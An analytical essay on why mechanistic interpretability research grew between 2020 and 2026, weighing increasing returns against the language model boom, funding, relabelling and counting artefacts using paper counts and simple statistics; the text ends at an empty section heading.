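# Why mechanistic interpretability grew: explanations other than increasing returns

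## What grew, and what an increasing-returns explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. People choose the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, but nobody writes the network's rules, and reading the numbers doesn't show why it works. In 2020 a handful of researchers worked on this problem under this name. By 2026 the field was one of the largest areas of AI safety research, which tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

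One explanation for the growth of mechanistic interpretability is increasing returns, meaning that each researcher who joined made the others more productive, so growth led to more growth. If this is right, it matters to anyone deciding where to work or give money. But there are several simpler explanations, and much of the evidence people cite for increasing returns would look the same if that explanation were false.

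### What the research looks at

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) sort methods for studying a neural network by what they examine. Behavioural methods compare inputs with outputs without looking inside the network. Attribution methods estimate which parts of an input, such as which pixels of a photograph, contributed most to the output. Concept-based methods search the network's internal state for an idea the researcher already has in mind, such as honesty. Mechanistic methods aim to reconstruct the computation itself, piece by piece, ideally in enough detail to write it down as explicitly as pseudocode.

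In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes how a language model (a network that produces text) outputs "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's researchers found that the model reaches this answer in two steps rather than recalling a memorised pairing. An internal part that represents Dallas activates a part that represents Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. Researchers call such parts features, and a group of features that work together a circuit. Amodei admits that people had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and that a model probably contains millions.

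### From vision models to safety work, 2020 to 2026

Researchers were studying the questions of mechanistic interpretability before the field had that name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts the field's modern history around 2014, when researchers made pictures of what an image network had learned and saw edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Language researchers had their own community, whose workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular in computational linguistics, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term.

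In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began Circuits, a series of articles about vision models. The opening article, *Zoom In* (2020), proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different models. A car detector, for instance, responds to wheels in the lower part of the picture. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set this work apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a decision and which many researchers had come to distrust.

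Several of the Circuits researchers then moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they turned from images to language. They soon described induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and use what came after it to predict the next one, so a model that has read "A B A B A" predicts "B". Then their progress stalled because most single neurons in a language model responded to many unrelated things. The researchers explained this by superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

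From 2023, researchers got around this with the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to break a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) into many parts that people may be able to interpret. Anthropic's first results prompted many follow-ups, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, writing in October 2024, cite eleven from that year alone. In one of these, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

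The field also became more visible to outsiders. Until mid-2023 its researchers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only meetings. In 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main AI conferences, hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, and a New England workshop series began. The interview study *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) listed the field among the three research directions that most excited its respondents.

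Mechanistic interpretability is a big field in 2026, though some of its growth may be relabelling of work that already existed. The survey by Barez and colleagues runs to more than 120 pages before its references and describes scattered research communities converging on one label. But the two best-known company teams have both turned away from the original aim of taking a network apart completely. Google DeepMind's team announced its turn to "pragmatic interpretability" in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's followed over the next year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words.

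The number of people and papers grew even though basic questions also remain open. Sharkey, Chughtai and 27 colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that many problems must be solved before many of the field's benefits can be realized. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly after all. If so, much of the work on sparse autoencoders was unnecessary.

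### The formula

Returns are increasing when output rises more than in proportion to the researchers and money put in. Economists often write this as

Y = A · R^β

where Y is output, R is the number of researchers, and A is everything else that affects output, such as computing power, software and the quality of the models available for study. The exponent β (beta) carries the whole question. Double the researchers, hold A still, and output rises by a factor of 2^β. With β at 1 it doubles, which is constant returns. With β at 0.8 it rises 1.74-fold, so returns diminish. With β at 1.2 it rises 2.3-fold, and returns increase.

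Now suppose that a field's yearly papers grow 7.7-fold. The researchers needed to produce that growth depend on β:

| β | Growth in papers | Growth in researchers needed | Papers per researcher, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.7-fold | 12.8-fold | 0.6 times |
| 1.0 | 7.7-fold | 7.7-fold | the same |
| 1.2 | 7.7-fold | 5.5-fold | 1.4 times |

The growth in papers is identical in every row, so an observer can't infer β from growth in size alone. They also need to know how many researchers there were, and even that may not be enough. If researchers grew 5.5-fold and papers 7.7-fold, β could be 1.2 with A unchanged, or it could equally be 1 with A up by 40 per cent because computers got cheaper or the models got better. Y is also hard to measure. Papers are easy to count, but a field can publish more of them per researcher without understanding networks any better.

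Donny Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three things that could push β above 1. Some things, such as technical standards, gain value as more people adopt them. Others need a large investment before they yield anything. People also get better with practice. In interpretability, shared tools are the obvious candidate. Once one team has written software for reading activations, every later team saves the months it would have spent writing its own. Practice is a less certain candidate, because a team of fixed size also learns over time, and that learning counts toward A rather than β.

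Set-up costs are a particular reason to expect increasing returns in very small fields. *A cause can be too neglected*, a forum post about animal welfare problems such as the treatment of baitfish, points out that nobody has built up the knowledge and that a new organisation has to staff itself entirely with beginners. In a comment on the post, Pablo Stafforini quotes Caspar Oesterheld's view that many interventions face increasing returns at first, through learning, economies of scale and specialisation. Feng expects most real cases to follow an S-shaped curve that is slow at first, then steep, then flat, so a field might have β above 1 with thirty researchers and below 1 with a thousand. A single β for the whole period from 2020 to 2026 is therefore an average at best.

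### Growing, attracting and becoming more productive

People who say that mechanistic interpretability "took off" may mean that it grew, that its popularity attracted more people, or that its researchers made one another more productive. Only the last of these is a claim of increasing returns.

Popularity is the explanation most easily mistaken for increasing returns, because a popular field attracts more people, which makes it more popular still. This is a form of feedback, which is any process by which a field's size at one time raises its size later, whether or not anyone becomes more productive. If every two researchers draw in one newcomer a year, perhaps by running a reading group or just by making the subject look popular, the field is 7.6 times as large after five years. If each person writes as many papers as before, papers have also grown 7.6-fold, and β is exactly 1. Even at β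 = 0.8, where researchers increasingly get in each other's way, papers would have grown fivefold, and a chart would still show accelerating growth.

Much of the evidence about interpretability is of this kind. The excitement that *Big Picture AI Safety* recorded shows that the field was popular, but is not evidence of output per head. Saphra and Wiegreffe give practical reasons why established language researchers took up the label: students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and "there is free pizza". Critics can accept all the growth and still deny that the field is productive, because a field could double every year without producing returns. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* has a section headed "High Investment, No Returns".

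A field can also have strongly increasing returns without growing. It might stay at ten people for a decade because nobody funds an eleventh. Increasing returns therefore explain growth only if size raises productivity and the higher productivity brings in people or money that would otherwise have stayed away. A student joining because the field is fashionable is not evidence of either.

### Why it matters to someone choosing a cause

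Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has a rule of thumb called the neglectedness heuristic, which favors problems that fewer people are working on, other things equal. The usual reason is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so latecomers get worse ones. In Feng's example, if one country already spends £50 a head on reducing poverty and another spends nothing, a cash gift should do more good in the second.

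An extra researcher adds about β · A · R^(β−1) to output, so whether they add more in a small field or a large one depends on β. Suppose two fields differ only in size, with 20 researchers in one and 500 in the other. If β is 0.8 in both, a newcomer to the large field adds about half as much as a newcomer to the small one, and the heuristic is right. If β is 1.2, the newcomer to the large field adds nearly twice as much, and the heuristic is wrong.

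We have no strong reason to assume that charitable fields have diminishing returns. In a competitive market, a firm with increasing returns can undercut its rivals and expand until its returns stop increasing. A research field has no such mechanism. It grows when donors and students notice it, and they may not notice its returns at all.

Feng's counterexamples to the neglectedness heuristic are solar energy and alternative proteins, where further investment in an already popular area may do more good than starting on something new. Mechanistic interpretability would be a natural addition. A movement that favors neglected problems helped bring people into this small field, and if the increasing-returns account is right, their arrival made each newcomer's work more valuable. But the example works only if β was above 1 for at least part of the period. If the field grew because the world suddenly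 became interested in language models, its growth is no argument against the heuristic. Nor could someone expect to repeat that growth by putting twenty people into another obscure subject, since doing so wouldn't create a similar surge of outside interest.

A second reason to favor neglected areas is that work in a crowded area is more likely to be work someone else would have done anyway. Increasing returns would not undermine this reason, so a β above 1 would weaken the neglectedness heuristic considerably but not refute it.

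### The rival explanations

Five other explanations can account for growth without any researcher making another more productive.

- The language model boom gave interpretability researchers a subject that everyone suddenly wanted explained; by the count of Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, language model papers at five leading AI conferences nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.
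- Funding may have come first and the researchers after it, since charities linked to effective altruism have given out millions in grants for this work.
- Open weights, the trained parameters of a model that its developer publishes, let anyone run the model and inspect its inside without a job at the company that built it.
- Careers may have pulled people in, through company jobs and through programmes such as MATS, which since 2021 has been a main way into the field for people from outside machine learning.
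- Ease of evaluation may have favoured interpretability over vaguer kinds of safety research, because a funder or reviewer can more easily tell what a project is and whether it succeeded.

In the formula, grants and jobs raise R. Open weights raise A, and so does easy evaluation if it gets more papers published for the same amount of work. The boom probably raised both. All five factors could have had their full effect with β at 1 or below.

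## Counting the growth and allowing for relabelled work

The amount of growth these explanations have to account for depends on what people count. Published totals of mechanistic interpretability papers run from a few dozen to about 13,000. Estimates of growth run from less than twofold over three years to nearly eightfold over two. Most of the spread comes from differences in definition. Some of the growth comes from researchers renaming work they were already doing.

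### Counting papers that use the name

The narrowest method is to count the papers that carry the label. Khanbayov and Kurban did this for 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 at five large AI conferences: ACL (language), CVPR (vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (general machine learning). They used software to extract candidate keywords from each paper's title and author-supplied keywords, then merged different forms of the same term using a fixed vocabulary for each conference. They counted 13 mechanistic interpretability papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, a 7.7-fold rise in two years.

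Anyone can repeat this count, because the data and code are public. But it misses papers about circuits that don't use the term in their title or keywords. It may also overstate the growth a little, because Khanbayov and Kurban published the three figures in a list of topics they picked for rapid growth between 2024 and 2025, and a topic that happened to have an unusually good 2025 was more likely to make the list.

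Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, an index of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 papers for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. That is also 7.7-fold growth, but the match is a coincidence because the years and publications are different. Small changes to the search change the count a lot. A search for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning" found 5 papers for 2024. A search for the original phrase in April 2025 returned 24 papers in total, although the yearly figures add up to 35, so presumably the query or the index changed between searches.

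Keyword searches can miss relevant work or catch irrelevant work, problems that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call exclusion and broadness. A search misses work that uses other words or appeared on a blog that the databases don't index. It also catches irrelevant work, because biologists, physicists and engineers talk about mechanistic explanations too. In PubMed, a medical index, most of the results concerned medicine, including a study of a brain cancer. When "neural networks" was added to the search, it missed relevant work instead.

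### Counting by method or by subject

A search can include the field's methods as well as its name. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 forum post that traces the history of AI safety through public data, counts papers on arXiv, a site where AI researchers post their work before or instead of formally publishing it. The search terms cover mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing (training a simple classifier on a network's activations to find out what information they contain).

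| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers posted | 34 | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| Compared with the year before | | 2.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |

Growth nearly stopped in 2022 and has sped up every year since, whereas the steady exponential rise the post describes would give roughly the same growth factor each year. An explanation of the field's growth should fit the timing of the slowdown and the later acceleration.

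An earlier version of the search included the word "interpretability" on its own and returned several times as many papers, most of them on general machine learning. According to the post, its author also kept adding synonyms to the searches during the project, and widening a search can make a field appear to grow.

Another approach is to sort papers by subject, whatever words the authors use. A 2026 classification of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 used a language model to read each title and abstract. The model placed 2,328 papers under AI safety and 657 of those under interpretability, more than under any other safety topic. (The match with the 657 preprints of 2025 is a coincidence.) This total covers eight years, so it measures the field's size rather than its growth. Most of the work is recent, however. Only 114 safety papers of any kind date from before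 2023, so at least 543 of the 657 interpretability papers date from 2023 or later. The classification had a separate category for explainable AI, so the total leaves out work on explaining AI decisions that has little to do with safety.

For language research, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted papers using the tracks into which conferences sort them. The interpretability and analysis tracks of ACL and EMNLP, another language conference, had 90 papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023, a 78 per cent rise and the fastest of any track that had existed since 2020. However, the definition of this category covers any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, so it would include a study that only tests how a model responds to misleading inputs.

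The largest figure by far, about 13,000 studies, comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an AI system that proposes and tests hypotheses about neural networks. The team assembled the studies under a mechanistic interpretability taxonomy to give the system background knowledge. They selected papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, added blog posts mainly from Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire, and had a language model label each document by what it studied, for what purpose and with which method. The methods include SHAP, an attribution method that doesn't require looking inside the network.

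Three people checked 100 of these records and found more than 90 per cent accurate. This suggests that the labels mostly fit the taxonomy, but it doesn't test whether the taxonomy is too wide. A broad collection makes sense for a system designed to find ideas, since an irrelevant paper does less harm than a missing one, but it is a poor measure of the field. Khanbayov and Kurban found 140 papers over three years. This collection has more than 90 times as many, and they could not plausibly have missed enough papers to explain the gap.

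Four of the counts give a growth rate:

| Count | What it covers | Papers | Total growth | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | The label, at five AI conferences | 13 (2023) to 100 (2025) | 7.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | The phrase, in Web of Science | 3 (2022) to 23 (2024) | 7.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | The label or two methods, in preprints | 34 (2020) to 657 (2025) | 19-fold | 1.8-fold |
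| Mosbach and colleagues | Interpretability and analysis tracks at two language conferences | 90 (2020) to 160 (2023) | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |

The 19-fold figure is the largest, but it covers five years and implies slower yearly growth than the 7.7-fold figures. Between 2023 and 2025, the years that Khanbayov and Kurban cover, the preprint count grew 5.3-fold.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

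Some of the disagreement between these counts comes from the word itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which people use it:

- In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causal mechanisms, meaning the steps inside a network that lead from an input to an output.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
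- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever comes out of the community that formed around the Circuits articles and the AI safety forums.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe and finds that a model's activations encode whether a noun is singular or plural. This finding is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because the model may contain the information without using it. To show that the model does use it, the researcher would have to change those activations and see whether the output changes. Some researchers want a still stricter definition that requires an explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output. Even induction heads would fail that test, since they explain only one step in how a model continues a repeating pattern.

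None of the counts uses the narrow technical sense, which would require reading the papers. Khanbayov and Kurban's keywords mostly reflect what authors call their own work, so their count is closest to a cultural definition. The preprint search is closer to the broad technical sense, and the count of 13,000 studies is about as broad as the broad cultural one. Comparing a starting figure from one of these counts with a final figure from another would mostly measure a change of definition.

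What authors call their work can also depend on whom they know. Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example from a 2022 guide to the field by Neel Nanda, one of its best-known researchers. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones matter. The guide listed this technique as mechanistic interpretability but classed the paper Nanda credited for it as something else.

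### How language researchers came to use the label

By 2016, language researchers were publishing studies of what neural networks had learned about grammar, and ACL gave interpretability its own track in 2020. So when Anthropic's researchers turned from vision to language in 2021, they were entering an established field. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic interpretability had been new in computer vision, but in language its aims and methods continued existing work.

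The two communities hardly noticed each other. The newcomers came from outside language research, and sometimes from outside machine learning. Many worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. They shared their work on forums that few language researchers read, and some people in AI safety argued against formal publication because it might help others build more powerful AI. When the newcomers' papers began to appear at academic conferences, language researchers complained that the papers ignored or repeated earlier work, and one joked on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

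Many of the same language researchers then began to call their own work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to money and social influence. They cite grants from effective altruist charities and a professor's remark that people who have not yet started a doctorate are most excited about mechanistic interpretability. A supervisor who wants to recruit those students has a good reason to use the term.

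The argument is plausible and fits the timing, but its evidence is a history of the two communities and a collection of social media posts. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't count how many papers changed their label. They also don't think relabelling explains everything, since they credit the newcomers with much of the recent growth in interpretability research.

If they are right, relabelling is a case of feedback without increasing returns. A larger field offers more grants and students, so more people adopt its name, which makes the field look larger still. But putting "mechanistic" in the title of a probing study doesn't make the research more productive.

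### How much relabelling could add

The number of labelled papers, L, is the product of two things:

L = s · W

The number of labelled papers is W × s, where W is the number of papers that do the relevant kind of work and s is the share of them that use the label. If W triples while s rises from 30 to 75 per cent, the number of labelled papers grows 7.5-fold. More than half of the labelled papers at the end would then have the label only because s rose.

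There was plenty of work to relabel. In 2023, ACL and EMNLP alone published 160 papers on interpretability and analysis, while Khanbayov and Kurban found only 13 papers labelled mechanistic across the five conferences they studied. Even if most of the 160 were not mechanistic by any technical definition, relabelling a small share of them could have greatly increased the labelled count.

An obvious check is to compare growth under the narrow label with growth in interpretability as a whole. Khanbayov and Kurban report that papers on "interpretability" reached 4.4 times their 2022 level in their best year between 2023 and 2025. Growth factors multiply, so estimating the effect of relabelling would mean dividing 7.7 by 4.4, not subtracting. But the base years don't match, because the 4.4 starts from 2022 and the 7.7 from 2023.

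The mismatch makes a large difference. Suppose interpretability peaked in 2025. If it grew at an even pace from 2022, it grew about 2.7-fold between 2023 and 2025, and the mechanistic label outgrew it by a factor of 2.9. If all the growth came after 2023, the factor is only 1.75. If most of it came in 2023, the factor is higher than 2.9. Relabelling may also affect the comparison, because an author who replaces the keyword "interpretability" with "mechanistic interpretability" lowers one count and raises the other.

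Two comparisons avoid the problem of base years. Between 2022 and 2024, Web of Science papers on "explainable artificial intelligence" rose 2.1-fold, from 934 to 1,963, while papers with the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" rose 7.7-fold. Between 2020 and 2023, the preprint count rose 3.7-fold, while the count for the language conference tracks rose 1.8-fold. The newcomers preferred machine learning conferences to language ones, so the language tracks mostly reflect the older community's growth.

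So the label grew two to four times as fast as the wider subject. The difference is an upper limit on relabelling rather than an estimate of it, because some researchers did change what they were doing, for instance by giving up saliency maps to study circuits. Khanbayov and Kurban note that no similar topic shrank as mechanistic interpretability grew. This is only weak evidence against wholesale renaming, because when the number of papers is rising everywhere, an older topic can lose authors to a new label and still grow.

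### Chance in a base of 13 papers

The 7.7-fold figure is also calculated from a very small starting number. A few different reviewer decisions or keywords could easily have changed the 2023 count from 13 papers to 9 or 17, which would have made the growth 11-fold or 5.9-fold.

Statisticians usually handle this by treating each count as Poisson, which is how the number of events in a year varies when they occur independently at some underlying rate. The standard deviation of such a count is about its square root, so 13 papers come with an uncertainty of about 3.6 either way. For the ratio of two counts, the calculation is easiest with logarithms:

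standard error of ln(100/13) = √(1/13 + 1/100) ≈ 0.295

A 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Since 1.96 × 0.295 is 0.578, and e^0.578 is 1.78, the range runs from 7.7 ÷ 1.78 to 7.7 × 1.78, or from about 4.3 to 13.7. Almost nine-tenths of the variance comes from the base-year count of 13 papers, so a larger count for 2025 would hardly narrow the range.

This range is wide enough that returns could be diminishing or strongly increasing. If the number of researchers grew 5.5-fold, β is 1.2 at 7.7-fold growth in papers, as in the earlier table, but 0.86 at 4.3-fold growth and 1.54 at 13.7-fold. The difference might depend on a handful of papers in 2023.

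The Web of Science count starts from 3 papers, and the same method gives a range of about 2-fold to 26-fold for its growth, so it is nearly useless as a measure of growth. The preprint count starts from 125 papers in 2023, and its 5.3-fold growth has a range of 4.3 to 6.4.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The Poisson calculation assumes that papers appear independently, but one team may submit four at once, and one popular method may prompt a dozen follow-ups in the same year. The calculation also doesn't account for mistakes in assigning keywords or for the choice of definition.

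### What conference counts miss

Khanbayov and Kurban count only papers in each conference's main programme, leaving out workshops and the ACL's secondary "Findings" publications. They acknowledge that this may undercount new topics, which often appear there first. Conference counts also leave out forum posts and reports that companies publish on their own websites. These omissions are serious for mechanistic interpretability because Anthropic published the discovery of induction heads, and much of its early work on sparse autoencoders, on its own site.

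Missing work makes the field look smaller, but it distorts the growth rate only if the missing share changes. If a community does the same amount of research every year but sends 10 per cent of it to conferences at first and 30 per cent two years later, its conference count triples even though its research output hasn't grown. If a similar shift happened between 2023 and 2025, correcting for it would reduce the 7.7-fold growth to 2.6-fold.

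The size of the shift is unknown, but its timing makes growth look faster than it was. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the move out of the forums to mid-2023. Researchers submitted papers for the 2023 conferences between autumn 2022 and May 2023, before or just as that move began. The base year therefore falls when the smallest share of the field's work went to conferences, and the 2025 count comes after many of its researchers had started to submit. The preprint count has the same bias, because the forum community rarely posted on arXiv either.

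The conference figures more likely overstate the growth than understate it, because the move out of the forums is well documented and happened right at the start of the period. But the later counts would be too low if companies now keep more of their results on their own websites, or if researchers send more work to the new specialist workshops than to the main conferences.

Counting everything is hard because a single project may appear as a forum post, then as a preprint, and finally as a conference paper. Wang and colleagues merged duplicate records for this reason, but the blog posts in their collection come mostly from two companies, so it would not capture the early forum work either. A better count would start with the forums, link each post to any later paper, and date the project by its first appearance.

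### A procedure for counting

Anyone measuring the growth should choose a definition before looking at any totals and apply it to every year. For testing increasing returns, the most useful definition is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, whatever it is called. This includes a 2019 study of how a language model's neurons track grammar and excludes a 2025 paper whose only connection to mechanistic interpretability is a keyword.

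Researchers measuring the growth should use at least two counts that are prone to different errors, covering the same years. A keyword count is quick and easy to repeat, but it also rises when existing kinds of work take on the label. Having people or a language model sort abstracts by subject reduces that problem, especially if the label is deleted from the abstracts first, but some abstracts will be misjudged. A sample of papers from before 2021 would help to measure relabelling directly. If many of them fit the definition of mechanistic interpretability without using the name, much of the later growth in the label's use is not growth in the work.

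From 2023 to 2025, conference keyword counts grew 7.7-fold (error range 4.3 to 13.7) and preprint counts grew 5.3-fold (4.3 to 6.4). The two estimates are compatible, and about fivefold is the safer figure. Relabelling and the move out of the forums probably inflate both, so the research itself may have grown less than that.

The number of researchers has to come from the same set of papers, for example by counting their authors. If someone includes the relabelled papers of language researchers but takes the headcount from a list of AI safety staff, output per researcher will seem to have risen, and the estimate of β will be above 1 even if nobody became more productive.

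## Subtracting the growth of AI research and the language model boom

The number of labelled papers rose from 13 to 100, but almost any topic would have gained papers as the conferences grew, and almost any topic connected with language models would have gained more. Subtracting both effects leaves roughly a doubling between 2023 and 2025 to explain. This result depends heavily on the starting year, and if the count starts in 2022, there may be no growth left to explain.

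### Three counts from the same conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban counted all papers, language model papers and mechanistic interpretability papers at the same five conferences. They classified a paper as a language model paper if its extracted keywords contained "language model".

| Papers | 2023 | 2025 | Growth | Logarithm of growth | Share of 2.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 100 | 7.7-fold | 2.04 | 100% |
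| Language models | 944 | 3,720 | 3.9-fold | 1.37 | 67% |
| All papers | 12,121 | 19,800 | 1.6-fold | 0.49 | 24% |

The calculation uses logarithms because growth factors multiply. A field that triples from one cause and doubles from another ends up six times as large, with no obvious way to divide the new papers between the two causes. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition (ln 6 = ln 3 + ln 2), so each cause gets a definite share.

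If mechanistic interpretability had only kept pace with the conferences, it would have grown 1.6-fold, which is 24 per cent of the actual rise on this scale. If it had kept pace with language model research, it would have grown 3.9-fold, or 67 per cent. The 67 per cent replaces the 24 per cent. Adding them would count the growth of the conferences twice, because the language model papers appeared at those same conferences. The growth can also be split into factors that don't overlap:

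7.7 ≈ 1.63 × 2.41 × 1.95

The conferences accepted 1.63 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2023. Language model papers rose from 7.8 to 18.8 per cent of accepted papers, a factor of 2.41. The number of mechanistic interpretability papers per 1,000 language model papers rose from about 14 to about 27, a factor of 1.95. On a logarithmic scale, these three factors account for 24, 43 and 33 per cent of the rise in mechanistic interpretability papers.

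The factor of 1.95 is the growth left after subtracting outside causes, meaning anything that would have enlarged the field even if its researchers had no effect on one another. Increasing returns could explain at most this remainder, and part of it is due to funding, open models, jobs and everything else that the language model count doesn't capture.

The small base of 13 papers makes the remainder uncertain too. With the same method as for the 7.7-fold figure, the standard error of its logarithm is

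√(1/13 + 1/100 + 1/944 + 1/3,720) ≈ 0.297

which gives a 95 per cent range of about 1.1 to 3.5. At the bottom of that range, the remainder is 6 per cent of the field's growth. At the top it is nearly half.

The preprint count in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* has a larger base and grew 5.3-fold over the same two years. Dividing by 3.9 leaves a smaller remainder, 1.3, with a range of 1.1 to 1.6. However, this compares preprints with conference papers, and preprints about language models may have grown at a different rate.

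Khanbayov and Kurban's total for all papers seems to include ACL papers from outside the main programme, although they describe their data as main-programme papers only. They count 4,547 ACL papers in 2025. Silva (2026) sorted papers from ten conferences for *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI safety research treats race, and found 1,698 in ACL's main programme that year. Replacing their ACL figures with Silva's changes the growth of the conferences only from 1.63-fold to 1.68-fold. The effect on the language model count could be larger, because ACL is a language conference.

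### Starting in 2022 instead

A count that starts in 2023 misses the first big jump in language model research, which followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 language model papers in every year up to 2022, then 944 in 2023. Language model papers therefore grew more than 10.9-fold from 2022 to 2025.

Interpretability as a whole reached only 4.4 times its 2022 level in its best year. If that year was 2025, the remainder is about 0.4. A remainder below 1 means that interpretability grew more slowly than language model research, which leaves no extra growth for increasing returns to explain. The preprint count grew 8.1-fold from 2022, from 81 to 657, so its remainder is also below 1, at less than 0.75.

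The label "mechanistic interpretability" would show much more growth from a 2022 base, since hardly any conference papers used it then. Khanbayov and Kurban's figures for it come from a list restricted to topics that first appeared between 2022 and 2024. Use of any new label grows enormously from the year it first appears, so this growth would mostly reflect the label's newness.

The right starting year is unclear because research takes time. A student who saw ChatGPT and changed topic in early 2023 might have had a paper at a conference in 2024. If interpretability follows language model research with a delay of about a year, its growth from 2023 to 2025 should be compared with the growth of language model research from 2022 to 2024.

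*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify papers related to large language models from the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers at 77 computer science conferences. It counted 2,027 such papers in 2022, 3,854 in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024, a 3.5-fold increase in two years.

| Interpretability papers | Period | Their growth | Language model growth | Remainder |
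|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, five conferences | 2023–2025 | 7.7-fold | 3.9-fold | 1.95 |
| Preprints | 2023–2025 | 5.3-fold | 3.9-fold | 1.3 |
| Preprints | 2022–2025 | 8.1-fold | over 10.9-fold | under 0.75 |
| All interpretability, five conferences | 2022 to best year | 4.4-fold | over 10.9-fold | about 0.4 |
| Label, with a year's delay | 2023–2025 | 7.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.2 |
| Preprints, with a year's delay | 2023–2025 | 5.3-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |

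The two counts of language model papers differ most at the start of the boom. Between 2022 and 2023, the keyword count rose at least 2.8-fold, whereas the count by Xia and colleagues rose 1.9-fold. The latter count is broader and starts from a higher base because it includes papers on earlier models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, even if they never use the words "language model". With the keyword count, the remainder after a year's delay would probably be smaller than in the table.

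### Other topics that grew as fast

If mechanistic interpretability had grown in a way that no other topic did, that would suggest something special about its community. But Khanbayov and Kurban list several topics that grew at least as fast between 2024 and 2025:

| Topic | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation (a model looks up documents before it answers) | 22 | 97 | 4.4-fold |
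| Language model agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) | 12 | 51 | 4.3-fold |
| Video generation | 20 | 84 | 4.2-fold |
| Flow matching (a way of training generators of images and other data) | 30 | 118 | 3.9-fold |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 | 100 | 3.7-fold |
| Scaling laws (how performance changes with a model's size and training) | 19 | 63 | 3.3-fold |

Mechanistic interpretability ranks ninth of the ten topics in the full list, but this doesn't mean it grew slowly, because Khanbayov and Kurban included only new topics that they picked for their fast growth. The list does show that growth of this size was fairly common among new topics. A topic could also grow this fast without being about language models, as flow matching and video generation did.

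A fairer comparison uses topics that nobody selected for their growth. Khanbayov and Kurban followed the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022 and found that 30 of them at least tripled by their best year between 2023 and 2025. Interpretability was one of the 30, growing 4.4-fold. Generative models grew 4.8-fold, and federated learning, which trains a model on data spread over many devices, grew 2.5-fold. The conferences themselves grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so interpretability roughly doubled its share of papers, while federated learning's share barely changed.

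The comparison with AI safety research counts most against the idea that interpretability had a special advantage, because the two grew at similar rates. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, an 8.0-fold rise, against 7.7-fold for mechanistic interpretability. The classification of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers gives 7.4-fold for safety over the same years. About a third of Silva's safety papers in 2025 are about interpretability, so the comparison is partly between the field and itself. Still, preprints also grew at similar rates from 2022 to 2025, 8.9-fold for safety of all kinds and 8.1-fold for interpretability.

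The growth of safety research should not be subtracted as if it were an outside cause, because interpretability may have drawn people into safety and the same funders supported both. But if interpretability grew about as fast as the research around it, the cause may well have acted on safety research in general. Increasing returns within interpretability would then explain little of its growth.

### How the boom could have brought people in

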